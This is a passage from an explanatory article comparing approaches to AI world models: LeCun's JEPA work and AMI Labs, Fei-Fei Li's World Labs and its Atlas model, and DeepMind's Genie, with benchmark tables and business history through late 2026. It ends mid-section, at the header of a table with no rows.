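Assran and colleagues tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They ran each task ten times in each laboratory and compared the results with those of Octo, a vision-language-action model, which they had trained further to imitate the people in the same robot dataset.

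| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

This is the best evidence so far for LeCun's approach. Octo had already learned from over a million robot recordings, while V-JEPA 2-AC used 23,000, so the encoder's training on internet video probably made up for the shortage of robot data. But the numbers are rough. The robot grasped the box in 5 of 20 trials but picked it up and placed it in 13 of 20, which also requires a grasp, so the details of each trial must have mattered a lot. Octo was also weak by 2026 standards, so beating it is little evidence of how V-JEPA 2-AC would compare with the robot models companies now use.

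The group also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, Nvidia's 7-billion-parameter video generator. They gave both models the same kind of planner and ran them on one graphics card in one of the laboratories. Cosmos reached the right position in 80% of trials but never picked up and placed an object. V-JEPA 2-AC did so with the cup in 80% of trials and with the box in 50%. Both models grasped the box in only 20% of trials.

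V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each move, while Cosmos took four minutes, even though V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated ten times as many candidates. Cosmos therefore spent about 0.3 seconds per candidate and V-JEPA 2-AC about 0.002, a 150-fold difference. Here, LeCun seems right that generating images wastes computing power when a robot only needs to choose a move. The comparison can't show whether Cosmos had learned less about objects, because Cosmos evaluated far fewer candidates.

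Even at 16 seconds per move, planning how to pick up and place one object could take nearly five minutes, because the task took up to 18 moves. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, because the model had to infer from the image which way "left" was for the arm. And they had to help with the planning by supplying three photographs for each pick-and-place task, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The system worked toward each photograph in turn, on a fixed schedule.

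They kept the plans short for two reasons. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, and prediction errors accumulate because the model uses its own predictions as input. LeCun considers the second problem fatal in LLMs. His solution for robots is to observe the world again after every move, which corrects the error. An LLM agent can correct its errors in much the same way by running its program and reading the error message.

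### When a JEPA learns the right variables

A model can predict its own representations well even if they don't match anything useful in the world. In late May 2026, LeCun's circle posted two papers on this problem. One gives a proof about what LeJEPA learns, and the other reports tests that current models mostly failed.

For the proof, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, imagined a world with hidden variables z, such as the angles of a robot's joints. A camera turns these into images in some complicated way, and an encoder turns the images back into numbers, h(z). Training pulls the representations of neighbouring frames together and keeps the overall cloud Gaussian. Klindt and his co-authors proved that, under certain conditions, the best possible encoder must give

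h(z) = Qz

where Q is a rotation or reflection. The encoder has then recovered the true variables, although it may have turned the axes round.

The reason is that distorted variables are harder to predict. Suppose each true variable has a correlation of ρ = 0.9 with its own value in the next frame. If a number in the representation follows the variable in a straight line, it also has a correlation of 0.9. If it follows the variable's square (suitably adjusted), the correlation drops to 0.9² = 0.81, and for the cube it drops to about 0.73. In general the correlation is

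w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

where the weights w add up to 1 and describe how much of the number is straight, squared, cubed and so on. The total is highest when w₁ is 1, so training favours the undistorted variable.

The conditions are demanding. The variables must be independent of one another, change in the same random way over time and follow a bell curve. The paper also proves that, among worlds with independent variables and this kind of random change, the guarantee holds only for bell curves. To test how much this matters, the researchers trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the poses came from a bell curve, a linear formula recovered 95% of the variation in the joint angles. When the poses came from an arm performing tasks, a linear formula never recovered more than about half. Plans based on the second encoder also took longer routes.

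Klindt and colleagues suggest collecting data through nearly random movement. This is easy in a simulator but awkward elsewhere, since people in internet videos nearly always act on purpose. They argue that important variables may be roughly Gaussian anyway because each is the sum of many small influences, but acknowledge that this is an argument and not evidence. They also prove that the guarantee weakens gradually when training falls short of the optimum, though that proof still assumes a Gaussian world.

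Even a perfect result leaves the variables mixed. One number might combine the position of the cup with the position of the robot's hand. This doesn't affect a planner that only measures distance to a goal, because the mixing is a rotation, which leaves distances unchanged. But *DSReg* (October 2026) points out that a controller that should move one object, or a monitor that watches one factor, needs that factor on its own. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) shows that a JEPA can recover the variables separately if it also learns from actions and further assumptions hold. This suggests that a machine may have to act, not just watch video, to learn which variables are which.

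### A change of background

The other paper from May, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), presents a common test platform and uses it to compare how LeWorldModel and its rivals cope with small changes. LeWorldModel is tiny: it has about 15 million parameters and represents each frame with 192 numbers, according to *LLMs Predict Words. World Models Predict Physics* (2026), a report by outside testers.

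In Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time. DINO-WM, which adds a predictor to an image encoder that Meta had already trained, scored 92%, and a network that imitated expert demonstrations scored 75%. On a second task, moving a cube, DINO-WM scored 86%, imitation 84% and LeWorldModel 72%. So a world model isn't necessarily better than copying an expert, at least on tasks with plenty of demonstrations.

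Then Maes and colleagues altered the look of Push-T. In this harder version LeWorldModel managed only 50.8% before they changed anything.

| Change | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the background | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Colour of the agent | 12.0% | 18.0% |
| Colour of the block | 22.0% | 18.0% |
| Size of the block | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Shape of the block | 12.0% | 8.0% |

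The background result is awkward for LeCun because JEPA is supposed to leave out irrelevant details, and the colour of the background doesn't affect how a block slides. The result probably arises because JEPA's loss encourages a network to drop details it can't predict, rather than details that don't matter. A background that never changes is perfectly predictable, so the loss doesn't encourage the network to drop it, and the training data contains no other colour.

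Different training can reduce this brittleness. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) trained an encoder to give two scenes similar representations if the same actions would have similar consequences in both. With 1,000 training samples on Push-T, changes to the scene's appearance cut the model's success rate by an average of 7.8%, compared with 47.6% for DINO-WM. More varied training data might also help, and V-JEPA 2's million hours of video are more varied than one simulated game. The tests show that a small JEPA trained on one narrow task doesn't become robust merely by predicting representations, but they don't show that every JEPA is this brittle.

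Maes and colleagues also found that prediction error was a poor guide to whether a plan would succeed, since the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. LLM developers can expect better performance on many tasks as loss falls, but JEPA developers may have no comparable measure.

### Could a generative model learn as much?

At a machine learning conference in July 2026, Pascale Fung of AMI Labs argued that JEPA has a structural advantage over generative world models, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. The results in *V-JEPA 2* give her some support. On a test of recognising hand movements, V-JEPA 2 scored 75.3% at standard resolution, compared with 56.1% for VideoMAEv2, a network of about the same size that learns by filling in missing pixels. On recognising objects in photographs, V-JEPA 2 scored 84.6% and VideoMAEv2 scored 71.4%. The survey *World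 Models* adds that the image version of JEPA needed much less computing power than networks that reconstruct images.

But the two networks learned from different videos, and the VideoMAEv2 scores came from earlier publications, which may have used a different testing method. Assran and colleagues warn that such comparisons are between whole systems, not training methods. Networks that learned to match pictures with captions did even better at recognising objects, scoring up to 88.0%. Predicting latents is therefore a good way to learn about movement, but not the best way to learn to recognise objects.

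Dreamer 4's success in Minecraft is evidence in favour of generative models, which can also produce accurate geometry. World Labs reports that its generator Atlas outperforms leading models that specialise in reconstructing real scenes in 3D. A model that had learned only surface appearance could hardly do this, but producing accurate geometry is different from predicting what will happen when someone pushes the cup.

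Reconstruction also helps preserve details whose importance nobody knew in advance. A hairline crack in a cup is a few pixels wide and hard to predict, so a JEPA may drop it, but the crack matters a great deal if a robot is about to pour boiling water into the cup. A network trained to redraw the cup is penalized, at least slightly, for leaving the crack out. Developers can also watch a generated video and see where it goes wrong, whereas a list of 192 numbers needs further analysis.

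The comparison with Cosmos used the same planning method and hardware for both models, but the models differed in size and training videos, and the planner considered a different number of candidates for each. A fair test would use two networks of the same size, trained on the same videos, one to predict pixels and the other to predict latents, with the same planner and number of candidates.

Other researchers are combining JEPA with the systems it was meant to replace. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to an LLM so that it could answer questions about videos, and the combined system scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, a record at the time for models of its size. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes several robot systems that use JEPA inside a vision-language-action model, including one that adds frozen JEPA features to an existing model to better capture how scenes change. JEPA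 may prove most useful as a component of such systems, which would show the method's value but would not support LeCun's claim that the field has to abandon LLMs.

### How much of the 2022 design exists

V-JEPA 2-AC has perception, a world model and a simple actor, but no hand-written drives and no critic. It scores actions only by how close their predicted result is to a photograph of the goal. This works for a cup on a table but would work poorly for loading a dishwasher. Someone would first need a photograph of those particular dishes in the machine, and a robot that put the plates in different slots would score worse even if it loaded them equally well.

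V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel also lack the variable z, so each makes a single prediction where LeCun wanted a range. In his example of a fork in the road, suppose cars go left (−1) and right (+1) equally often. The single guess with the smallest average squared error is 0, which puts the car in the middle of the fork. LeCun criticises pixel prediction for failing to handle an unpredictable world, but prediction in latent space has the same problem whenever the unpredictable part matters.

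LeCun also wanted planning at several levels, with a broad goal such as "get to the airport" broken down into small steps such as "stand up". In V-JEPA 2's experiments, people did the higher-level planning by choosing the photographs. *Vision-Predictor-Action* mentions recent work on planners with several levels. None of the experiments above comes close to matching the ten-year-old in LeCun's lectures who clears the table.

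### From Meta to AMI Labs

LeCun spent five years at Meta as founding director of its research laboratory, FAIR, and seven as chief AI scientist, according to Introl's *World Models Race 2026*. He was already calling his programme "Advanced Machine Intelligence" (AMI) at Meta. In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said he disliked the term "artificial general intelligence" because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized", and that he pronounced AMI like the French word for friend. He left at the end of 2025 and used the name for his new company, in which Meta did not plan to invest.

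AMI Labs announced a $1.03 billion funding round in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Introl reports that the company first discussed raising €500 million, about half as much. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes the round as reportedly the largest seed round, or first major funding round, for any European startup. According to The Sociable, Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions led the round, and Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures and Temasek also took part.

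LeCun is executive chairman and keeps his professorship at New York University. The chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who previously ran Nabla, a company that makes AI assistants for doctors. Saining Xie is chief science officer, and Michael Rabbat, one of the senior researchers on V-JEPA 2, is vice president of world models. The company is based in Paris and planned further offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore. Tech Times reported that it had roughly a dozen staff in early June 2026, so it had raised more than $80 million per person.

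Nabla agreed to let LeBrun leave in return for "privileged access" to AMI's models, according to TechCrunch's *Who’s behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ startup*. VentureBeat's *three ways ai is learning to understand the physical world* says the partners want to simulate busy healthcare settings and reduce the mental load on staff. A hospital ward is full of people whose decisions depend on things no camera can see. The published JEPA experiments described here, on tasks such as pushing blocks, give little reason for confidence that the method would work there.

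AMI has also explored manufacturing and biomedicine, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article from September. Rabbat said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans in public. In June, Tech Times had found no product and described a research programme that would take years. The two papers from May 2026 list LeCun under New York University and list no author under AMI, so they don't show what the company's own models can do.

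## What is Fei-Fei Li's case for spatial intelligence?

Fei-Fei Li agrees with LeCun that a machine cannot learn how the physical world works from language alone. But she proposes the kind of model he has dismissed, one that generates the scenes it predicts. Li became famous for ImageNet, a huge database of labelled photographs that helped make deep learning possible. In early 2024 she founded World Labs with Justin Johnson, Christoph Lassner and Ben Mildenhall. The company's models turn text and pictures into three-dimensional scenes that people can explore, and Li also wants to use them to train robots.

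### What language leaves out

Li set out her argument in November 2025 in *From Words to Worlds*. She wrote that LLMs are "wordsmiths in the dark" that know a great deal but have no experience of what they write about. They lack spatial intelligence, her term for the ability to perceive, generate, reason about and act in three-dimensional space. People use it to park a car, catch a set of keys or pour coffee while half asleep. Li believes that the rest of human thinking rests on this ability, because animals could sense and move long before any of them could speak, and babies learn through play before they learn to talk. Even if that is true of people, it may not be true of machines, which have learned things in a different order and could write proofs before they could load a dishwasher.

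Li also takes examples from history, including Eratosthenes, who calculated the size of the Earth in ancient Greece. He measured an angle of 7 degrees in Alexandria at a moment when the sun cast no shadow in Syene. Li says that text alone can't capture this kind of reasoning, but most of it fits in a sentence: 7 degrees is about 1/51 of a circle, so the Earth's circumference is about 51 times the distance between the two cities. An LLM can do that calculation, but text could not supply the angle, which had to be measured in the physical world.

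Li's claims about AI are easier to test. She wrote that the best models that handle both text and images rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, or at showing an object from a new angle. She was describing the models of late 2025, so the claim may not hold for newer ones. She blamed part of the weakness on the way such models store images and video, as a one- or two-dimensional sequence of tokens, which makes it hard even to count the chairs in a short video. Suppose a camera pans across a room with four chairs and then back. The video shows every chair twice, and a system that stores only the sequence of frames has to work out that the eight sightings are of four chairs. If it stored each chair's position in the room, it would only have to count the positions.

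Li says a world model must generate worlds that stay consistent in appearance, geometry and physics. It must also accept many kinds of input, such as text, images, depth maps and gestures, and output the next state of the world when given an action. World Labs' Marble, which the company opened to everyone two days after the essay, met only part of this definition. It produced consistent scenes from mixed inputs, but the scenes did not respond to a push. In *What Comes After ChatGPT?*, a podcast from the following month, Li, Johnson and colleagues (2025) discussed physics as the part still missing.

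### Why Li puts simulation first

In June 2026 Li and her team at World Labs sorted world models by what they output. A renderer outputs pixels for people to look at, a simulator outputs the state of the world, and a planner outputs actions. DeepMind's Genie 3 counts as a renderer. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge*, Li gives the example of a new hospital wing, which a renderer might depict beautifully without capturing whether the building would stand up or how people would move through it.

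Li considers simulators the most important of these systems, though they get the least attention. If a program stores the shape, position and weight of a cup, it can draw the cup from any side and calculate whether a push will tip it over. A program that can only draw the cup lacks the weight it needs for that calculation. So Li thinks rendering and planning can both follow from simulation, and she wants a single model that does all three.

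V-JEPA 2-AC is a counterexample to part of this, because it picked up cups by comparing lists of numbers, without producing a 3D model of the cup. A robot can therefore plan without a simulator in Li's sense, at least for short tasks with photographs of the goal. Her argument is stronger when a person or another program has to use the result. An architect who wants to know whether a bed will fit through a hospital door needs the door's width in centimetres, which no one can read directly from JEPA's lists of numbers.

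Li acknowledges that simulators are hard to build. Three-dimensional data that includes materials and physical properties is orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video, and simulating solid objects, fluids and cloth together takes orders of magnitude more computation than simulating just one of them.

### The painting on the wall

LeCun and Li differ on how much detail a model should include. LeCun gives the example of a camera panning across a room. Nobody can predict the painting on the far wall, so he wants the model to leave it out. But a film-maker who uses Marble to design a set wants the painting. Their disagreement is therefore partly about what the model is for, and they could both be right about their own users. Robots are the difficult case, because Li also wants to train them, and a robot clearing a table has no use for the painting.

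Generative models also have a way of handling uncertainty that the JEPA robots described above lack. In LeCun's example of a car at a fork in the road, a diffusion model can predict a left turn in one run and a right turn in another, because each run starts from different random noise. A planner may have to generate many of these possible futures to estimate how likely each one is.

Li wrote in 2025 that a world model needs powerful latent representations, but that it must also be able to output an explicit state that people can observe. She also wants to copy what worked for LLMs, and called for designs that can learn from the world's images and videos on the scale at which LLMs learn from text. LeCun wants the field to move away from LLMs, whereas Li treats language as one input among several. In a November 2026 talk reported in 凤凰网's *547亿元收购后首次同台！李飞飞对话苏姿丰，详解统一世界模型Atlas* (2026), she said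 that frontier language models and specialised models each have their strengths.

Li's position is therefore easier to defend than LeCun's. If a general-purpose LLM learned to handle space as well as people do, LeCun would be wrong that LLMs are a dead end. Li would still be right that AI needs spatial intelligence, but wrong to expect that it would require a new kind of model.

### How Atlas predicts the next view

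In 2025 Li said one unsolved problem was finding a training task for world models as simple and general as predicting the next token. World Labs offered its answer in September 2026 with Atlas, which predicts the next view. Given some pictures of a place and a new camera position, it generates what that camera would see.

This task can teach a network about depth. When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift further across the picture than distant ones:

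shift = f × b / Z

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels, b is how far the camera moves and Z is the distance to the object. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a move of 10 cm, a cup 1 m away shifts by 100 pixels and a wall 5 m away by 20. A network that gets the cup's distance wrong will draw the cup in the wrong place, and training will correct the error. If the developers know where the camera was, nobody has to label the distances. But no number of photographs of a motionless table will show how heavy the cup is or how easily it slides. Video can show some of this, and Atlas learned from video as well.

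World Labs trained Atlas from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data, and describes it as an autoregressive diffusion transformer. In other words, it generates pictures by diffusion, but uses the same type of network as an LLM and, like an LLM, builds on what came before. To make a new view:

1. Atlas encodes the pictures it receives and attaches each one to a position in 3D space. World Labs calls the result a shared spatial context.
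2. The user specifies the new camera's position and angle as exact geometry. A text instruction such as "pan left" would leave the distance open.
3. Atlas turns noise into the picture that this camera would take, using the context to keep it consistent with the other pictures.

An LLM's context is a sequence, so the sentences in it have no location in space. In Atlas, by contrast, a user can place pictures of two unrelated rooms a few metres apart, and the model will generate a hallway between them. It can produce up to a minute of 1440p video along a path the user draws.

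With more pictures, Atlas invents less. World Labs demonstrated this by asking for an aerial view of a house and garden using only photographs taken on the ground:

| Photographs supplied | What Atlas showed correctly | What it made up |
|---|---|---|
| The garden | The garden | Everything else |
| The garden and a cottage | The garden and the cottage | The main house |
| The garden, the cottage and the main house | The whole scene | Nothing, according to World Labs |

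Atlas can take more than a hundred pictures at once, but World Labs says two or three are usually enough for a faithful reconstruction. It reports that Atlas, given that few, beat the best models trained only for 3D reconstruction. World Labs ran these comparisons itself and published no paper at launch. 凤凰网 reports that Atlas also came first in Rapidata's ranking of camera motion. That ranking concerns rendering and is little evidence of whether Atlas could serve as the simulator that Li considers most important.

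Reconstruction is also hard to score when there are few pictures. Researchers can hide a real photograph and compare it with the model's version, but if no other picture shows that part of the scene, a sensible guess will still look wrong. Invented details hardly matter for a film set, but they could for a robot, because an invented doorway looks as solid on the screen as a real one.

### What a 3D scene adds to a video

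A generated video of a room shows only the views along one camera path. Anyone who wants another angle has to run the model again, and the room may come out different. Like Marble, Atlas can also output an explicit 3D scene, which stores the surfaces themselves. Other software can then measure a doorway, move a table or check whether a robot's elbow would hit a wall, and can do so thousands of times without running the generator again.

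Yunzhu Li, a robotics researcher who now works with Fei-Fei Li, said in 钛媒体's *World Labs收购SceniX后，李飞飞与李昀烛揭秘具身智能终局* that many video models lack this consistency. If a robot pushes an object and the object vanishes, he said, the robot can't learn whether the push was a good one.

In an explicit scene, two generated surfaces may pass through each other unnoticed on screen, and a physics engine will then produce nonsensical results. The scene also needs information about mass, friction and movement before a robot can use it to predict what a push will do. World Labs had to look outside the company for some of that expertise.

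### SceniX and the turn to robots

SceniX, a start-up that built simulations for robots, signed up as a Marble customer in late 2025. In the conversation that 钛媒体 transcribed, Fei-Fei Li told the investor Martin Casado that she was surprised to learn the account belonged to Yunzhu Li, who had once done postdoctoral research with her. World Labs bought his company in July 2026.

SceniX calls its method "real-to-sim-to-real". Its engineers record a real workplace, including how objects respond when pushed, and build a digital copy in which the same action should have the same result. A robot can then practise in the copy before it starts work in the real place, including in situations too rare or dangerous to arrange there. Yunzhu Li said that making the copy was still expensive. World Labs' ability to rebuild a scene from a few photographs could make it cheaper, and SceniX brought the knowledge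 of simulation and robots that World Labs lacked.

He also explained how one model could serve as both simulator and planner. Besides predicting the next state, it would need a policy, a rule for choosing what to do:

next action = π(current state, goal)

The same network could learn both tasks if developers trained it on states and actions together. Fei-Fei Li said she would not rule out a World Labs model that outputs actions, which would put the company in direct competition with developers of robot models.

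At a robotics conference in November 2026, Li presented work in which robots trained entirely in simulation and then operated in the real world without further training. 凤凰网 reports that World Labs was still testing how useful Atlas is for this. In June, Li had warned that almost all impressive robot videos came from tightly controlled laboratories and involved few kinds of object and short tasks. The same caution applies to her own demonstration. A good test would compare robots trained in Atlas's scenes with robots trained in hand-built scenes on the same real tasks.

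Yunzhu Li expects robots to succeed first on factory lines, then in places such as warehouses and restaurants, and only later in homes. Household chores such as LeCun's dishwasher example would therefore come late, although cleaning is what people most want robots to do. In a survey Yunzhu Li worked on with Fei-Fei Li, about a third of the more than a thousand tasks that people wanted robots to do involved cleaning.

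### AMD and the cost of computing power

World Labs raised $230 million in 2024 at a valuation of about $1 billion, and another $1 billion in February 2026 at an estimated $5 billion, according to *AMD 要给 GPU 换一种活法* (旧叔, 2026). The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD both held shares. On September 28, 2026, AMD agreed to buy the company for $8.2 billion in stock.

The sale closed on November 13, 2026, and AMD paid with 14,978,322 new shares, according to an AMD regulatory filing cited by 권 (2026) in *AMD, '월드랩스' 인수 완료…페이페이 리 앞세워 '피지컬 AI' 공략*. 虎嗅网 (2026) reports in *曾在餐馆打工的她，创业不到3年，把公司卖了82亿美元* that World Labs had about 70 employees and had only just begun to sell its products. Li is now AMD's chief scientist and reports to its chief executive, Lisa Su. Johnson and Mildenhall still lead the World Labs team with her.

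In its statement on the sale, World Labs (2026) said that it needed to scale up its work, reach more people and get "closer to the hardware". It did not say that it needed money. Li made the point about hardware more strongly in a post quoted in *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li’s physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion* (Oreskovic, 2026), where she wrote that without a focused hardware effort, AI is "hobbled in efficiency. And scale."

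This suggests Li saw independence as a handicap even with a billion dollars of new funding. Her technical approach makes this worse. If Atlas keeps improving with more training compute, as World Labs expects, the company will always have a reason to buy more, and it has to compete for chips with LLM developers that already have large revenues. AMD makes the chips, so it can supply them without paying another company's profit margin. The purchase price was only about 1% of AMD's market value.

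But the sale doesn't prove that an independent world-model laboratory can't cover its costs. AMD offered about 64% more than the February valuation, which would tempt the owners of even a healthy company. The two companies had also worked together since 2025 to run World Labs' models efficiently on AMD's chips, and Li's team can now influence the design of future chips, which it couldn't have done by renting computing power. AMI Labs, which raised a similar sum in March, will be a better test if it stays independent, although LeCun's models may need less computing power because they don't generate pixels.

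In an interview reported in *Fei-Fei Li is settling into AMD* (Hinchliffe, 2026), Li called the sale "quite a natural event" and said there was room in the world for "more than one type of models". She has not presented it as a victory over LLMs, and the company she now helps to run sells chips for all types of models.

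## Why does Google DeepMind pursue both routes?

Google DeepMind builds Gemini, a leading family of LLMs, and Genie, a series of interactive video world models. Demis Hassabis co-founded the lab in 2010 and ran it until August 2026. He thinks a complete AGI, by which he means a system with every cognitive ability people have, must understand the physical world as well as language. DeepMind also builds world models because AI agents need somewhere to practise. In October 2026 it combined the two, and Gemini now plans events inside the worlds that Genie generates.

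### From games to Gemini

Hassabis worked on simulation before he worked on AI. In 2003 his games studio released Republic, which simulated a fictional country but was too ambitious for the computers of the time. In 2007, as a neuroscientist, he studied the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and imagination. In a June 2026 interview, he linked the two subjects by describing human imagination as a kind of physics simulator, according to 凤凰网's *“现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026).

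DeepMind's early programs learned by playing Atari games, Go and StarCraft. In its announcement of Genie 2, Google DeepMind (2024) said games were attractive because they are safe, varied and easy to score. One of these programs, MuZero, learned its own world model in 2019. It played Go, chess and Atari games without knowing the rules in advance. Its model predicted only what its planner needed, such as the reward and the value of a position, without reconstructing the board. So DeepMind had a successful planner with a latent world model almost three years before LeCun's position paper, although MuZero learned from scores and LeCun wants machines to learn mostly by watching.

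ChatGPT changed DeepMind's priorities. Google declared a "code red" in late 2022, merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, under Hassabis in April 2023, and released Gemini that December. DeepMind continued to work on agents, but wrote in 2024 that there were too few rich and varied environments for training general ones. People have to build each video game by hand, whereas a world model could produce a new environment from a one-sentence description.

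### What Hassabis thinks is missing

In December 2025 Hassabis named world models and continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends, among the things AGI still needed. Bouchard (2025) noted both in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, after listening to DeepMind's podcast. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI and said "one or two more breakthroughs" might be necessary. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) lists the gaps he identified there: learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Of these, only planning is obviously connected to world models.

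Hassabis made his clearest statement about the two routes in June 2026, in the interview that 凤凰网 transcribed. The journalist Reed Albergotti asked whether AGI would come from models like Anthropic's Mythos, which write software and might soon improve themselves, or would need Gemini's mixture of text, images and video. Hassabis replied that DeepMind pursues several routes at once, and that a complete AGI would have to understand the physical world. He said robots and assistants in smart glasses need this understanding.

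Hassabis described what a finished AGI system must be able to do, but left open the order in which it learns. 凤凰网 goes further than his answer when it summarises his view as being that improvement through text and code alone cannot produce AGI. A system that became very good at programming could help build the world model it lacked, then learn about the physical world from it. Hassabis also said that DeepMind's video generators, Veo and Omni, eventually feed back into its main models, so he seems to expect the two routes to merge.

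Meanwhile, his forecasts have become much shorter:

| When | Hassabis on AGI |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | Five to ten years away |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years |
| June 2026 | Three to five years away |
| August 2026 | "Close at hand" |
| October 2026 | Two to three years away |

Hassabis made the October forecast in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The article cites progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, as one reason for the forecast. Drug discovery has little to do with Genie or robots. But Hassabis's definition of AGI covers all human cognitive abilities, so the new forecast implies that machines will also catch up with humans in the physical world within two or three years.

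### The quarrel over "general intelligence"

Hassabis and LeCun argued in public in December 2025. LeCun had said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS", because human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to us. He said people are bad at chess compared with computers, for example, because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides.

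Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he argued that brains and AI foundation models are approximately Turing machines, the theoretical computers that can carry out any computation. He wrote that such a system could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He added that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

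The example of chess and the 747 is more persuasive than the argument about Turing machines. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory can also run any computation, yet nobody calls one generally intelligent. The important question is how much a system can learn from the time and data it has. LeCun's complaint about LLMs concerns this question, and Hassabis's argument about what is possible in theory does not address it.

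The two men agree more about what to build than this exchange suggests. On the same podcast, LeCun defined intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using the predictions to plan, and Hassabis had put world models on his own list that month. They differ over LLMs, which LeCun wants to replace and Hassabis expects to add to.

### Colleagues who put more weight on language models

Some people at DeepMind are more confident in LLMs than Hassabis was at Davos. Adam Brown, a researcher there, defended them in a debate with LeCun, arguing that next-token prediction is a simple rule that, at a large enough scale, produces the complexity people recognise as understanding. Shane Legg, another co-founder, said in December 2025 that "minimal AGI" could arrive by 2028. The Decoder describes minimal AGI as agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks, a lower standard than Hassabis's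 "all", so a system could meet it without being able to do physical chores such as loading a dishwasher.

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on August 5, 2026, to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the change to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, now runs DeepMind as a senior vice president and reports to Pichai. He is responsible for model development, research and the Gemini app, according to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis wanted time for "the big picture" and also planned to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs.

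The change may be smaller than it looks. Peers writes in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory day to day. He also isn't an LLM specialist by background, since he started DeepMind's deep learning team and worked on DQN, its program that learned to play Atari games.

But Kavukcuoglu took over while Gemini was in trouble. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates, and three DeepMind engineers blamed the company's failure to prioritize coding. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes one of them as saying that coding was now in "big focus". The company still released Genie 4 less than three months later, when it could easily have cut its world-model research to free people and chips. By the end of November, Kavukcuoglu was telling the Financial Times that Google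 was back among the leaders, according to *구글 딥마인드 수장 “AI 선두권 복귀”…AGI 개발 속도* (이, 2026).

### How Genie learned controls from unlabelled video

A world model must link each action to its result, but gameplay videos on the internet don't record which buttons the player pressed. DeepMind's first Genie model, from early 2024, inferred the actions from the video alone. Jake Bruce and colleagues trained it on 30,000 hours of footage from two-dimensional platform games.

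A tokenizer compressed each frame into a grid of tokens, drawn from a fixed vocabulary much like an LLM's. A latent action model then compared the frames up to a given moment with the frame that came next, and described the difference with one of only eight codes:

code = A(frames 1 to t, frame t + 1)

A second network had to guess the next frame from the earlier frames and the code:

guess = B(frames 1 to t, code)

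Training made the predicted frame as close as possible to the real one. A choice among eight codes carries only three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture. The code was therefore most useful when it recorded what the earlier frames could not show, which in a platform game is mostly the player's action. If a character is standing still at the edge of a ditch, the earlier frames already show both, and the code only has to add "jump".

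The third part, the dynamics model, predicted the tokens of the next frame from the earlier tokens and the codes. After training, DeepMind no longer needed the network that inferred the codes, because a person picked a code from one to eight and the dynamics model predicted the next frame from it. The codes had no names, so players had to learn by trial which one meant "jump", but each code kept roughly the same meaning across games.

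These codes serve the same purpose as the variable z in LeCun's design, which records whether the car at the fork went left or right. Genie is a generative model of the kind LeCun rejects, but it had a working version of this variable, which V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel lack.

Bruce and colleagues also checked whether the codes matched real actions. They used Genie to label videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a platform game outside Genie's training set, and trained an agent to imitate the labels. Given 200 examples that linked codes to real buttons, the agent did as well as one trained on the expert's button presses. Everyday video would be harder, because a person's actions are not the only thing that can't be predicted from earlier frames. If a dog runs across a kitchen, a code might record the dog's movement instead of the cook's.

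### What Genie 2, 3 and 4 added

Genie 1 made flat, blurry worlds and generated about one frame per second, according to Kowatek's *Google’s Genie 2 “world model” reveal leaves more questions than answers*. Later versions were sharper and faster, but session length has not grown steadily.

| Version | What was new | Picture and speed | Duration or memory | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
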